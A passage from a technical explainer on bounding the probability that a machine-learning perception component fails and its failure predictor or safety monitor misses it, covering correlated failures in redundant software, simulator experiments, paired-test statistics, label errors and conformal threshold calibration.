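where E means the average over the operational distribution. The first term on the right is the team's answer, the average fault rate times the average miss rate. The covariance measures whether the two rates rise and fall together. To calculate it, take each condition, multiply the fault rate's deviation from its average by the miss rate's deviation from its average, and average the products over all conditions.

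In the example, the averages are 1% and 9.5%. In clear weather, the fault rate is 0.9 percentage points below average and the miss rate is 4.5 points below. In rain, they are 8.1 and 40.5 points above. The covariance is therefore

0.9 × (−0.009 × −0.045) + 0.1 × (0.081 × 0.405) = 0.36%.

Adding the team's 0.095% gives the true 0.46%. Nearly all of the covariance comes from rain, where both components do badly.

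Popov and Strigini write an equivalent formula in terms of coverage, so their covariance has a minus sign. They stress that nobody knows the sign of the covariance term in general. For example, a predictor that flags unusual images might catch most faults in rain but miss many in clear weather, where a misread image looks ordinary. If the miss rates are swapped, to 50% in clear weather and 5% in rain, the run-weighted average is 45.5% and multiplying gives 0.455%, but the true joint probability is 0.09%. Multiplying can therefore give a result about five times too low or five times too high, so it provides neither an upper nor a lower bound.

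Multiplying by an averaged miss rate assumes that the miss rate is no higher in the conditions that produce the most faults. This can be confused with assuming that faults and the predictor's silence are independent. In the original taxi test they were strongly dependent, as they must be for the predictor to be useful. The predictor was silent on 94% of all runs but on only 10% of the runs with a fault.

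Calculating the joint probability separately for each kind of weather and adding the results removes the error in the example. But the same problem can recur within one kind of weather. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 rainy runs take place in drizzle and have 11 faults, of which the predictor misses 10%. The other 200 take place in downpours and have 80 faults, of which it misses 55.5%. The miss rate over all rainy faults is still 50%, but a team that weighted the two miss rates by the number of runs would get 19%. Splitting the runs further helps only as far as engineers can identify the conditions that matter and find enough faults in each to estimate a miss rate.

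### Why separately built components fail together

Reliability engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to protect computers against programming errors by having separate teams write the same program. Suppose two versions each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on 1 in a million demands. The probability model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) implies that they will usually fail together more often than that, even if the teams never communicate.

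The model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a team might have written. The difficulty of a demand x, again written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on it. Two isolated teams make two separate draws, so on any given demand both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, this becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

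The first term is what independence would give. The second, the variance of the difficulty, is positive unless every demand is equally difficult.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program that might be written handles 99% of demands correctly. On each of the remaining demands, a randomly drawn program fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Over all demands, it fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of demands, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the demand must be one of the difficult 1%, so the probability that the other program also fails rises from 0.58% to 64%.

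The best-known test of the independence assumption is reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs that passed 200 acceptance tests on a million random test cases and checked their answers against a trusted reference program.

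Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference was 100 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. One pair of programs, written at different universities, failed on 2,297 and 936 cases. They failed together on 325, compared with about two expected under independence.

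Some of the joint failures came from similar mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which earlier users had already debugged.

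They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it did not make multiple versions useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, majority voting among three programs was on average ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs. Redundancy therefore improved reliability on average, even though the experiment is evidence against predicting a system's reliability by multiplying failure rates.

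Better components do not necessarily reduce the problem. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a later study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, in which combining versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable. One likely reason is that improvement removes the easy failures first and leaves those that are hard for everyone.

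A perception network and its failure predictor are less alike than two programs written to one specification. The closer model is a generalization by Littlewood and Miller, in which the teams must use different methods, for example different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method A and B then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)).

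*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the system in this model need not do worse than independence predicts, because what is difficult for one method may be easy for the other. The covariance is then negative, and the system does better than predicted. The formula for perception and its predictor has the same form, with the miss probability m(x) replacing the second method's difficulty. A designer therefore wants a predictor that works best where perception works worst, such as a radar check for a camera that low sun can blind.

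Popov and Strigini are skeptical that checkers automatically have this advantage. Many engineers expect them to, because a checker is usually simpler than the main program and performs a different calculation, but it once seemed equally reasonable to expect separately written programs to fail independently.

### Hardware faults and design faults

A coverage figure measured in one environment is sometimes valid in another. Popov and Strigini give the favorable example of a computer exposed to cosmic rays, which occasionally disturb its circuits. To measure what fraction of the resulting errors a checker catches, engineers can place the computer in a stronger beam with the same mix of radiation and the same spatial distribution. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to expect the proportions of the different kinds to change, so the coverage measured in the beam should hold in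 service. It might not hold if a second fault struck before the computer had finished responding to the first, but engineers can check whether this is likely by comparing the fault frequency with the response time.

Their unfavorable case concerns mistakes in the software itself. Testers insert a standard set of programming errors into several competing products and rank the products by how many they tolerate. The real errors in each product may look nothing like the inserted ones, so the measured coverage may be wrong by a different amount for each product, which may make even the ranking wrong.

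Perception faults resemble the second case. They come from what a network has learned, and another network, or the same one after more training, will make different errors. Different errors can change a checker's coverage, which is the share of failures it catches. In a simplified version of Popov and Strigini's example, a program must calculate the sine of a number between 0 and 2, and a checker raises an alarm whenever the answer exceeds 1. The checker has 100% coverage with a program whose wrong answers are all around 1.3, but 0% with one whose wrong answers are all around 0.4.

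Similarly, a predictor that flags sudden jumps in the estimated position catches the errors of a network whose estimates flicker but misses those of a network whose estimates drift slowly. This can happen even when both networks err equally often in the same weather.

Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage is meaningful only for a particular pair of program and checker. Improving the main program can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose a repair removes a bug whose failures the checker always caught, but introduces a rarer one whose failures it always misses. The program then fails less often, but more failures go undetected. Without further evidence, an improvement is certain to be safe only if it corrects the program on some inputs and breaks it on none, which retraining a neural network does not guarantee.

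### A safer driver and a more dangerous car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and they saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The safety monitor, which stayed the same throughout, watched for imminent collisions and could trigger emergency braking. It contained no machine learning. It calculated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from two successive scans by LiDAR, a laser scanner that the driving network did not use.

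The 2,400 test scenarios covered every combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

To measure coverage, Terrosi and colleagues had to know what would have happened without the monitor. They first ran every scenario with the monitor off and recorded the network's actions. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only during the last two seconds before the known crash. Earlier braking on a false alarm could have prevented the dangerous situation, and the two runs would no longer have been comparable. Coverage was the share of the original crashes that braking prevented, so alarms that came too late did not count.

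In the default traffic, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, monitor off | Coverage | Crashes per km, monitor on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between C2 and C5, the network learned to avoid 42% of its crashes, but the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. With the monitor on, the car crashed slightly more often with C5 than with C2.

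This happened because further training more than halved the crashes that the monitor could prevent, but did not reduce the rest. Multiplying out the table shows that with C2, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometer and failed to prevent 0.12. With C5, it prevented 0.165 and failed to prevent 0.125.

The effect was larger in heavier traffic. With twice as many vehicles, C5 without the monitor crashed 26% less often than C2, but with the monitor on, it crashed 18% more often. C5 with the monitor did worse than C2 with the monitor at all four traffic levels. The monitor never made the car less safe, because the experiment did not let false alarms cause crashes.

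Terrosi and colleagues also predicted the crash rate for C5 by reusing the coverage measured with C2. Averaged over the traffic levels, the prediction was 0.107 crashes per kilometer, 39% below the observed rate of 0.174.

The 4% difference between C2 and C5 in default traffic is small enough to be chance, and Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The fall in coverage is much larger and appeared at every traffic level. Still, the experiment covered only one training history of one network, and the car was far worse than any real product, crashing every few kilometers even at its best. Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers only as proof that the effect can occur. They say the experiment does not show how common such reversals are in real vehicles, but that a safety argument cannot simply assume they are rare.

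The experiment also tested more than perception. The network turned sensor data directly into driving commands, so its failures included bad driving decisions as well as misread scenes. The result still weakens a common argument for separate sensors. The monitor shared neither sensors nor training with the network, yet its coverage depended heavily on which version of the network was driving.

### Shared causes in perception and its predictor

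Using different sensors helps against some causes of failure. Direct sunlight may blind a camera while a radar still measures distances normally. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies faults that redundancy does not cover. A software fault may freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. A calibration fault may shift the positions the system calculates while each sensor still appears healthy.

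A failure predictor can easily miss such faults. If the video freezes, the network keeps reporting an old position, and a predictor that looks for unusual images doesn't flag the frozen image because it is ordinary. If a knock has turned the camera slightly, successive position estimates may agree well with each other and all be wrong.

Sharing information between the two components can create another common cause of failure. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines a design in which a simple, verified safety layer may also use outputs from the learned perception layer, so engineers can no longer assume that the safety layer is free of faults. The paper proves that the original safety guarantee still holds if the shared output meets an independence condition. In its example, the shared output is lane detection. The car cannot drive safely without correct lane detection, whether or not the safety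 layer uses it, so sharing it does not make the car depend on anything new.

Keeping the training separate does not remove dependence either. Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often neural networks misclassified the same images in three standard collections of handwritten characters and small pictures. Even for the networks that differed most in training data, design and starting values, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. To see what that means, suppose each of two networks fails on 1% of images. Independence would have both fail on 0.01% of images. With a correlation of 0.60, both fail on

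0.01² + 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.60%,

which is 60 times as many.

Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Simulated sensors that viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles reduced the correlation more efficiently. The remaining correlation was still too high to reduce the amount of test data needed by as much as independent errors would.

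These networks performed the same simple task, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a perception network and its predictor. But a far smaller correlation would matter when failures are rare. In the calculation with two failure rates of about 1 in 30,000, a correlation of 0.001 would raise the probability of a joint failure from 1 in a billion to about 33 in a billion.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) provide more direct evidence for a perception network paired with learned predictors in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They tested failure predictors for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 photographs containing people. They counted a photograph as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Three of the predictors learned what the detector's internal features normally look like on safe photographs and flagged deviations. Their AUROCs were between 52% and 54%, barely better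 than guessing. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs, and at most 65.5% of those in the photographs that these predictors accepted. Evidently, the detector's internal features often looked normal when it missed someone.

Zimmermann and colleagues' own predictor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They trained it on photographs labeled by whether the detector had missed anyone. It reached an AUROC of 92.9%, and the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the predictor accepted. The first three predictors had no failure labels, so the comparison with them is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. However, a predictor trained with the same labels on DINO's features alone raised the share found only to 69.1%. The detector's features were therefore useful when combined with DINO's and with failure labels.

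*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) compared two estimators of whether an object detector's predictions were wrong, one that shared the detector's internal features and one that did not. On 375 reserved images, the estimator with shared features identified errors better in 15 of 16 experimental conditions. But its Brier score, which measures the accuracy of estimated probabilities, was better in only 4 of the 16. A safety argument needs accurate probabilities, and ranking errors better did not reliably improve them.

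The tests by Zimmermann and colleagues also suggest that a detector and its predictor can get worse in the same conditions. On six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the average share of people the detector found fell from 64.3% to 29.1%, and the predictor's AUROC fell from 92.9% to 80.3%. This pattern makes the covariance positive. However, an AUROC does not give the miss rate at the threshold in use, and some of these image types, such as cartoons, are rare on the road.

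The bad-weather photographs are more relevant to driving. The detector did about as well on them as on ordinary photographs, finding 66.1% of the people, but the predictor was much less useful. Rejecting the images it flagged reduced the share of overlooked people by 56.6% on ordinary photographs, but by only 15.6% in bad weather. A developer who assumed that the benefit measured on ordinary photographs would hold in rain and snow would have greatly overestimated it.

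Predictors that use different information can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the predictor based on the network's internal features was less effective on artificially corrupted images that caused errors. The predictor designed to recognize unfamiliar images rejected many of these, but it also rejected images that the network would have read correctly. On the main test set, adding the internal-features predictor to the other two raised the share of images with a caught error from 7.4% to 9.7%, and the combined gain was nearly the sum of the individual gains.

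## Estimating the joint probability from paired tests

Engineers can avoid modeling the dependence between perception and its predictor by testing the two together and counting the runs in which both go wrong. The count includes these joint failures whatever their cause. Popov and Strigini point out that observing any system for long enough, in operation or in realistic tests, measures its reliability. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the same point about systems of several agents. Recording the outcome of the whole system on every run gives a reliability bound that is valid for any number of runs, without assuming how the parts' failures are related.

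### The procedure

A paired test has five steps.

1. Freeze the perception network, the predictor and its alarm threshold. Fix the contract, the alarm deadline and the number of runs before testing starts.
2. Draw the runs from the operational distribution, so that rain, darkness and unfamiliar taxiways occur as often as they will in service.
3. In every run, record the true state, the perception output and the time of each alarm, all on the same clock.
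4. Compare the output with the truth to find the faults, and check whether an alarm came in time for each one.
5. Count the runs with a missed fault and divide by the number of all runs.

The second step rules out many existing test collections. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish assessment testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use, from debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible. A collection of difficult images is useful for debugging, but the system's failure rate on it depends mostly on how the testers chose the images.

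### Keeping the record going after an alarm

If an alarm triggers the fallback during a test, the record may stop too early to show whether perception would have failed. Suppose the predictor raises an alarm 20 seconds into a taxi run and the aircraft brakes. If the run had continued, the network would have misread a wet patch at 60 seconds, but the log contains a false alarm and no fault.

The count of missed faults is still correct for this exact system, because the fallback would also take over at 20 seconds in service. But the estimated fault rate is too low, and the data cannot support a later change of threshold. If engineers make the predictor less sensitive, the aircraft will reach the wet patch, and the old test has no data on what happens there.

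Testers should therefore log the alarms without acting on them, then apply the fallback rule during the analysis. A missed fault counts only if no earlier alarm would have ended the run.

Paired tests are easy to run in a simulator, where testers can repeat the same starting conditions with the predictor connected and disconnected. Terrosi and colleagues used a version of this method when they replayed a driving network's actions with emergency braking switched on. Replaying recorded camera images is more limited, because they no longer match what the aircraft's camera would see once it brakes or steers differently.

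Ignoring alarms on a real taxiway could be dangerous, so the test needs a ground-truth supervisor. An accurate reference, such as a surveyed positioning system, tracks the aircraft, and a safety pilot takes over only when the true position nears the limit. By then, the log usually contains the fault that caused the deviation. If the log contains no fault, the run counts toward the residual term of the safety inequality.

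A cheaper option is shadow mode, in which perception runs on a vehicle that someone else is steering. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose collecting evidence this way because failures then have no effect on safety. However, shadow mode opens the loop, so perception errors no longer affect where the vehicle goes. A good pilot stays near the center line, where TaxiNet classified 84.2% of positions correctly, and rarely visits the far left, where it classified only 25.4% correctly. A network steering by its own estimates would more often reach positions that it misclassifies, so a shadow test could understate its fault rate.

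### An upper bound from the count

The observed share of missed runs is only an estimate, and a safety argument needs an upper bound. Suppose N independent runs contain K missed runs. The 95% upper bound U is the joint probability at which a test of this size would produce K or fewer missed runs only 5% of the time:

P(at most K missed runs in N, if the joint probability is U) = 0.05.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which statistical software computes as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 and N − K. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) explains that, for a single frozen version of a system, the guarantee holds for any number of tests without a large-sample approximation. In the invented taxi test, 10 missed runs out of 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1% and an upper bound of about 0.17%.

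If the test contains no missed runs, the formula reduces to (1 − U)^N = 0.05, or

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is roughly 3/N.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this formula to a detector of AI-written text. Showing that its false-alert probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 human-written documents without a single false alert. Showing that a joint probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a missed fault, and each miss raises the requirement:

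| Missed runs | Runs needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true joint probability were 1 in 10,000 or higher, at most 5% of such tests would pass. Concluding that this system has a 95% probability of being safe enough would also require a prior belief about the system, which a later section discusses.

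A system that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. Even if the true joint probability is 1 in 30,000, a third of the target, the chance of completing 30,000 runs without a miss is only 37%. For a 90% chance of passing, the true probability must be about 28 times lower than the target.

Testers must also choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team plans 30,000 runs, sees one miss, and extends the test to 47,400 because the table allows one miss at that size. The team now has two opportunities to pass. If the true joint probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Teams that want to decide whether to continue based on the results need a sequential test.

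### Bounding the two rates separately

The other method is to bound the fault rate and the miss rate separately and multiply the bounds. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%, even if the errors are related. The product is then a 95% bound on the joint probability, provided the miss rate applies to the faults that occur in operation.

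For a target of 1 in 10,000, the two rates could each be 1%. Showing a miss rate below 1% at 97.5% confidence requires 368 faults with no misses, because 0.99^368 is just under 0.025. If 1% of ordinary runs contain a fault, collecting 368 faults takes about 37,000 runs, more than the 30,000 that the direct test needs.

Even then, the product is slightly above the target. With 368 faults in 36,800 runs, the upper bound on the fault rate is 1.11%, so the bound on the joint probability is 1.11 in 10,000. Counting missed runs directly in the same data gives 0 out of 36,800 and a bound of 0.81 in 10,000. The direct bound is tighter because it allows for chance in only one count.

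Factoring saves tests only if the team can get faults outside ordinary runs. Suppose 2,000 ordinary runs contain 10 faults, which bounds the fault rate at 0.92%. If the team obtains another 368 faults by simulation or by seeking out difficult conditions, and the predictor catches them all, its miss rate is bounded at 1%. The product of the two bounds is 0.92 in 10,000, reached with far less work than 30,000 runs. But the argument then depends on the collected faults being as hard to detect as those in service, which a later section examines.

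Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much two redundant perception networks could reduce the labeled data required. If the networks failed independently, the 1.5 trillion labeled frames in their best case would drop to 52 million. A correlation of just 0.01 between their failures would raise the figure to about 37 billion.

Proving that the correlation is low enough takes almost as much data as the direct test. To keep most of the saving, the correlation must be no larger than about the square root of p, the tolerated joint probability. Estimating it that precisely takes roughly z²/p paired observations, where z depends on the confidence level. For p = 1 in 10,000 and z = 1.645, that is about 27,000 pairs. A developer therefore cannot use a test for independence to justify multiplying the failure probabilities without losing nearly all the savings.

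### Adding evidence that the test does not contain

A paired test covers only the conditions its runs came from, so it gives no information about a vehicle that leaves its intended area of use. It also assumes that the recorded ground truth is correct. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula that includes these risks. Its example is a network that recognizes stop signs on German roads. A dangerous failure occurs when the network overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The target is for such failures to occur in at most 0.2% of images with a stop sign, at a confidence level of 99.99%.

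Let p be the probability that the network overlooks a sign within its intended scope, o the probability that it is used outside that scope, and d the share of failures that the predictor catches. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst outside the scope, where every use counts as a failure. This gives

P(undetected failure) ≤ p × (1 − o − d) + o.

The result increases with p and o and decreases with d, so a cautious estimate needs upper bounds on p and o and a lower bound on d. Kläs and colleagues correctly describe d as a lower bound and calculate it as one, but the inequality they print for it is reversed.

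Anyone who followed the printed symbol would set the limit on overlooked signs too high. In the example, the predictor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, with a lower bound of about 30% and an upper bound of about 56%. With o = 0.05%, the network can overlook at most 0.21% of signs if the lower bound is used, but the limit would appear to be 0.34% if the upper bound is used.

The formula also has a smaller error. The predictor can catch in-scope failures only on in-scope images, so the exact expression is p × (1 − o) × (1 − d) + o. The published version is lower by p × o × d, which makes it slightly optimistic. In the example, the difference is about 3 in 10 million, but it would grow if the system often operated outside its scope.

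The bounds on p and d each hold with 99.99% confidence, so together they support only 99.98% confidence. The value of o comes largely from fleet data and expert judgment, and any doubt about it lowers the confidence further.

The table shows how the example changes as Kläs and colleagues add each kind of evidence. The entries are the highest permissible upper bounds on the network's failure rate in the test.

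| Evidence included | All labels correct | 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus out-of-scope use | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus failure predictor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus location check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The location check uses satellite positioning to detect that the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that driving outside Germany accounts for half of all out-of-scope use and that the check catches 99% of it. They advise against claiming a similar numerical benefit for learned detectors of unfamiliar images. Nobody can measure what share of out-of-scope cases such a detector would catch, because nobody has a representative sample of them.

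In the example, engineers can bound undetected failures within the scope directly, without a separate bound on d. The predictor missed about 115 of the 200 failures in 100,000 images, and applying the binomial bound to that count gives 0.16%. Multiplying the separate bounds gives 0.26% × 0.70 = 0.18%, at slightly lower confidence. Adding the 0.05% for out-of-scope use brings both results above the 0.2% target. The formula is useful mainly for its additional terms, which engineers can add just as easily to the bound from a direct count.

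### From missed faults to harm

Counting missed runs treats them all as equally serious and ignores any harm that the fallback causes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measures that allow for both. They give each test scenario a safety score under three conditions: with perfect perception, with the real perception alone, and with the real perception plus a failure predictor. Then

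safety gain = average of (score with predictor − score without predictor),

residual hazard = average of (score with perfect perception − score with predictor).

These two measures add up to the hazard of the system without a predictor. A third measure, availability cost, is the average loss of useful operation that the predictor causes.

If the score is 0 for an undetected failure and 1 for anything else, the residual hazard is the joint probability. In the taxi test, the 90 caught runs give a safety gain of 0.9%, and the residual hazard is 0.1%. Other scores can reflect severity, for example by giving a lower score to misreading a stop sign as a speed limit than to misreading a limit of 30 as 20.

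If the score instead depends on whether the run ended in an accident, residual hazard measures the harm that the safety inequality bounds from above. It counts accidents that follow a false alarm but not missed faults that did no damage. The safety gain can be negative if the fallback causes more accidents than it prevents.

Guerin and colleagues compared the two scoring methods in two applications. In one, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers disturbed the camera images in 12 ways, including smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, for a total of 53 runs. The predictor checked the image contrast and whether detected objects appeared consistently from frame to frame. In the other application, a drone chose an emergency landing area from an aerial photograph, and the predictor re-examined each candidate area at higher resolution.

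| Application and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car, perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, unsafe candidate areas | 0.805 | 0.195 | not used |
| Drone, area finally selected | 0.108 | 0.212 | not used |

The car's predictor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside when scored by perception errors, but when scored by accidents it removed half, and availability fell by 80%. The drone's predictor caught about 80% of the hazard from unsafe candidate areas but reduced the hazard of the final choice by only about a third. If the predictor rejects a good area, the drone may have no safe alternative, and it then opens a parachute wherever it is.

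The accident figures for the car come from only about eight accidents, four of which the predictor prevented. Even if the 53 runs had been a random sample of real driving, the 95% upper bound on the share of accidents the predictor fails to prevent would be 81%. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, which favors the predictor. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of score can reverse a judgment about a predictor, but it doesn't provide a usable accident rate.

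The relation between the measures can also be used to check published results, because all predictors tested on the same perception errors should have the same sum of safety gain and residual hazard. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, compared five predictors for a car detector, including one that raised alarms at random. The sums range from 0.396 to 0.475, so the figures cannot all describe the same test set scored in the same way. The random predictor had the highest safety gain and the lowest residual hazard for missed objects, although its false alarms also reduced availability more than those of any other predictor. Without the random predictor for comparison, a reader might have credited two of the learned predictors with a benefit that came merely from raising many alarms.

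### Frames from the same drive

The binomial bound assumes independent tests, but camera frames are rarely independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs usually change gradually, so a system that enters a region of difficult inputs tends to stay there. An early failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions such as storms can steadily worsen.

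Suppose a team records 30,000 images without an undetected failure. If the images were independent, the upper bound on the joint probability would be about 1 in 10,000 per image. But suppose the images come from 30 drives of 1,000 images each, and the weather and light on a drive determine whether the system fails throughout it. The team then has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

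Most cases lie between these extremes. If undetected failures last ten images on average, as in the earlier example, a given failure rate produces only a tenth as many separate failures, so a test with no undetected failures is much more likely to happen by luck. The team would need about 300,000 images to support the same claim as 30,000 independent ones.

Gottschalk and colleagues counted frames taken 1 to 10 meters apart as separate tests, assuming that little correlation remains after 10 meters. That assumption may be reasonable for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car, but low sun or a dirty lens can affect the camera for many kilometers. Counting each whole run as one test is safer, but 200 taxi runs on the same foggy morning may still share one cause of failure, in which case it is better to count days.

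Pooling can also hide a condition in which a detector performs poorly. Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on street images and treated each of the 24,650 people in them as a separate trial. The detector found 65.3% of them overall, with hardly any statistical uncertainty, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people may provide less evidence than 22 independent trials would, because they could appear in just a few images that share the same fog.

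A pooled count gives a valid estimate of the overall joint probability if the runs are independent and come from the operational distribution. It does not bound the risk in a particular condition such as fog, and the overall estimate becomes wrong if fog is more common in service than in the test. If engineers record the conditions of each run, they can see which conditions have too little evidence.

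### Thresholds chosen on the test data

A developer who adjusts the predictor after seeing its misses cannot use the same misses to validate it. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a rule-based predictor caught 29 of 31 silent perception failures in 100 staged scenarios. Treating the 31 failures as an independent sample gives an upper bound of 19% on the miss rate. If the developers had then loosened the rules until the predictor caught the other two, and reported 31 out of 31, the calculated bound would have fallen to 9% without any new tests.

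The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of runs and validate it on another. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves that the exact bound then applies however the developers chose the threshold, because the number of failures in the second set follows a binomial distribution once the first set has fixed the threshold.

If data are too scarce to divide, developers can correct for the number of options they considered. *ShiftGuard* (2026) selects among 315 rules for accepting an image classifier's answers. To keep the total chance of a false guarantee at 5%, it limits each rule's chance to 0.05/315. Certifying an error rate below 5% then requires 171 accepted answers without an error, instead of the 59 needed for a rule fixed in advance. The correction remains valid when all the rules share the same data.

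For a joint probability below 1 in 10,000, choosing among 315 thresholds in this way would raise the number of clean runs required from 30,000 to about 87,500. The correction works only if developers list every option before looking at the results. It cannot account for informal changes, such as redefining a fault after watching the recordings.

### Labels with the same blind spots

A paired test may miss the most serious errors. If both the network and the person labeling the image overlook a distant pedestrian, the network's output matches the label and no error is recorded. Testers then count the run as correct if the predictor raises no alarm, and count a justified alarm as false if it does.

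Such omissions are common in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found 384 errors in the pedestrian labels of 1,497 images, including 228 pedestrians with no label at all. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found 17,371 missing labels for objects of all kinds in the training images, compared with 5,533 badly placed and 829 wrongly classified ones. That count includes areas the original labelers had marked to be ignored, so it overstates their mistakes. Most of the errors involved small objects, which detectors also tend to miss.

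Kläs and colleagues likewise expect images that are hard to label to be hard for the network. They therefore assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure and add the label error rate to the measured failure rate. In their example, a label error rate of 0.1% reduces the number of overlooked signs allowed in 100,000 images from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64.

This adjustment is not cautious enough once the formula includes a predictor. It multiplies the hidden failures by the same factor as the visible ones, which assumes that the predictor catches both equally often. But the test measured the predictor only on failures visible in the labels. If the predictor might miss all the hidden failures, the 0.1% should be counted in full, not multiplied by that factor, and the permissible failure rate falls from 0.11% to 0.07%.

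For a target of 1 in 10,000 runs, hidden faults in 0.1% of runs would be ten times the budget. Checking only the runs where the network and the label disagree would miss these faults, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement. Testers would have to check a random sample of apparently correct, silent runs against an independent source of truth. To bound hidden faults at half the budget, 1 in 20,000, they would have to check about 60,000 runs without finding one. At such low probabilities, recording the truth independently from the start is usually more practical, using a simulator's exact state or a reference sensor that does not share the camera's weaknesses.

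## Setting a predictor's alarm threshold with a proved miss rate

A paired test measures the miss rate of a predictor whose alarm threshold is already fixed. Engineers can instead choose an acceptable miss rate and calculate the threshold from recorded failures. The standard method, conformal calibration, can work with a few dozen failures and makes no assumption about the predictor's quality.

### Ranking a new fault among old ones

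Suppose the taxiing aircraft's predictor gives every image a suspicion score, and engineers have the scores of 19 perception faults (the calibration failures) from earlier runs. They set the threshold at the lowest of these scores, so an alarm sounds whenever a new score is at least that high.

The predictor will miss the next fault only if its score is lower than all 19. If the new fault arises in the same way as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest, so the miss rate is 5%. With M calibration failures and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the same argument gives

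P(miss given a fault) = k / (M + 1),

provided no two scores are equal.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new faults is equally probable. Faults drawn independently from the same operational distribution satisfy this condition. A new fault from a snowstorm would violate it if the nineteen old faults all came from dry days.

The score can come from any predictor because only the ranking matters. But a bad predictor gives faults and ordinary images similar scores, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faults will also raise alarms on most ordinary images.

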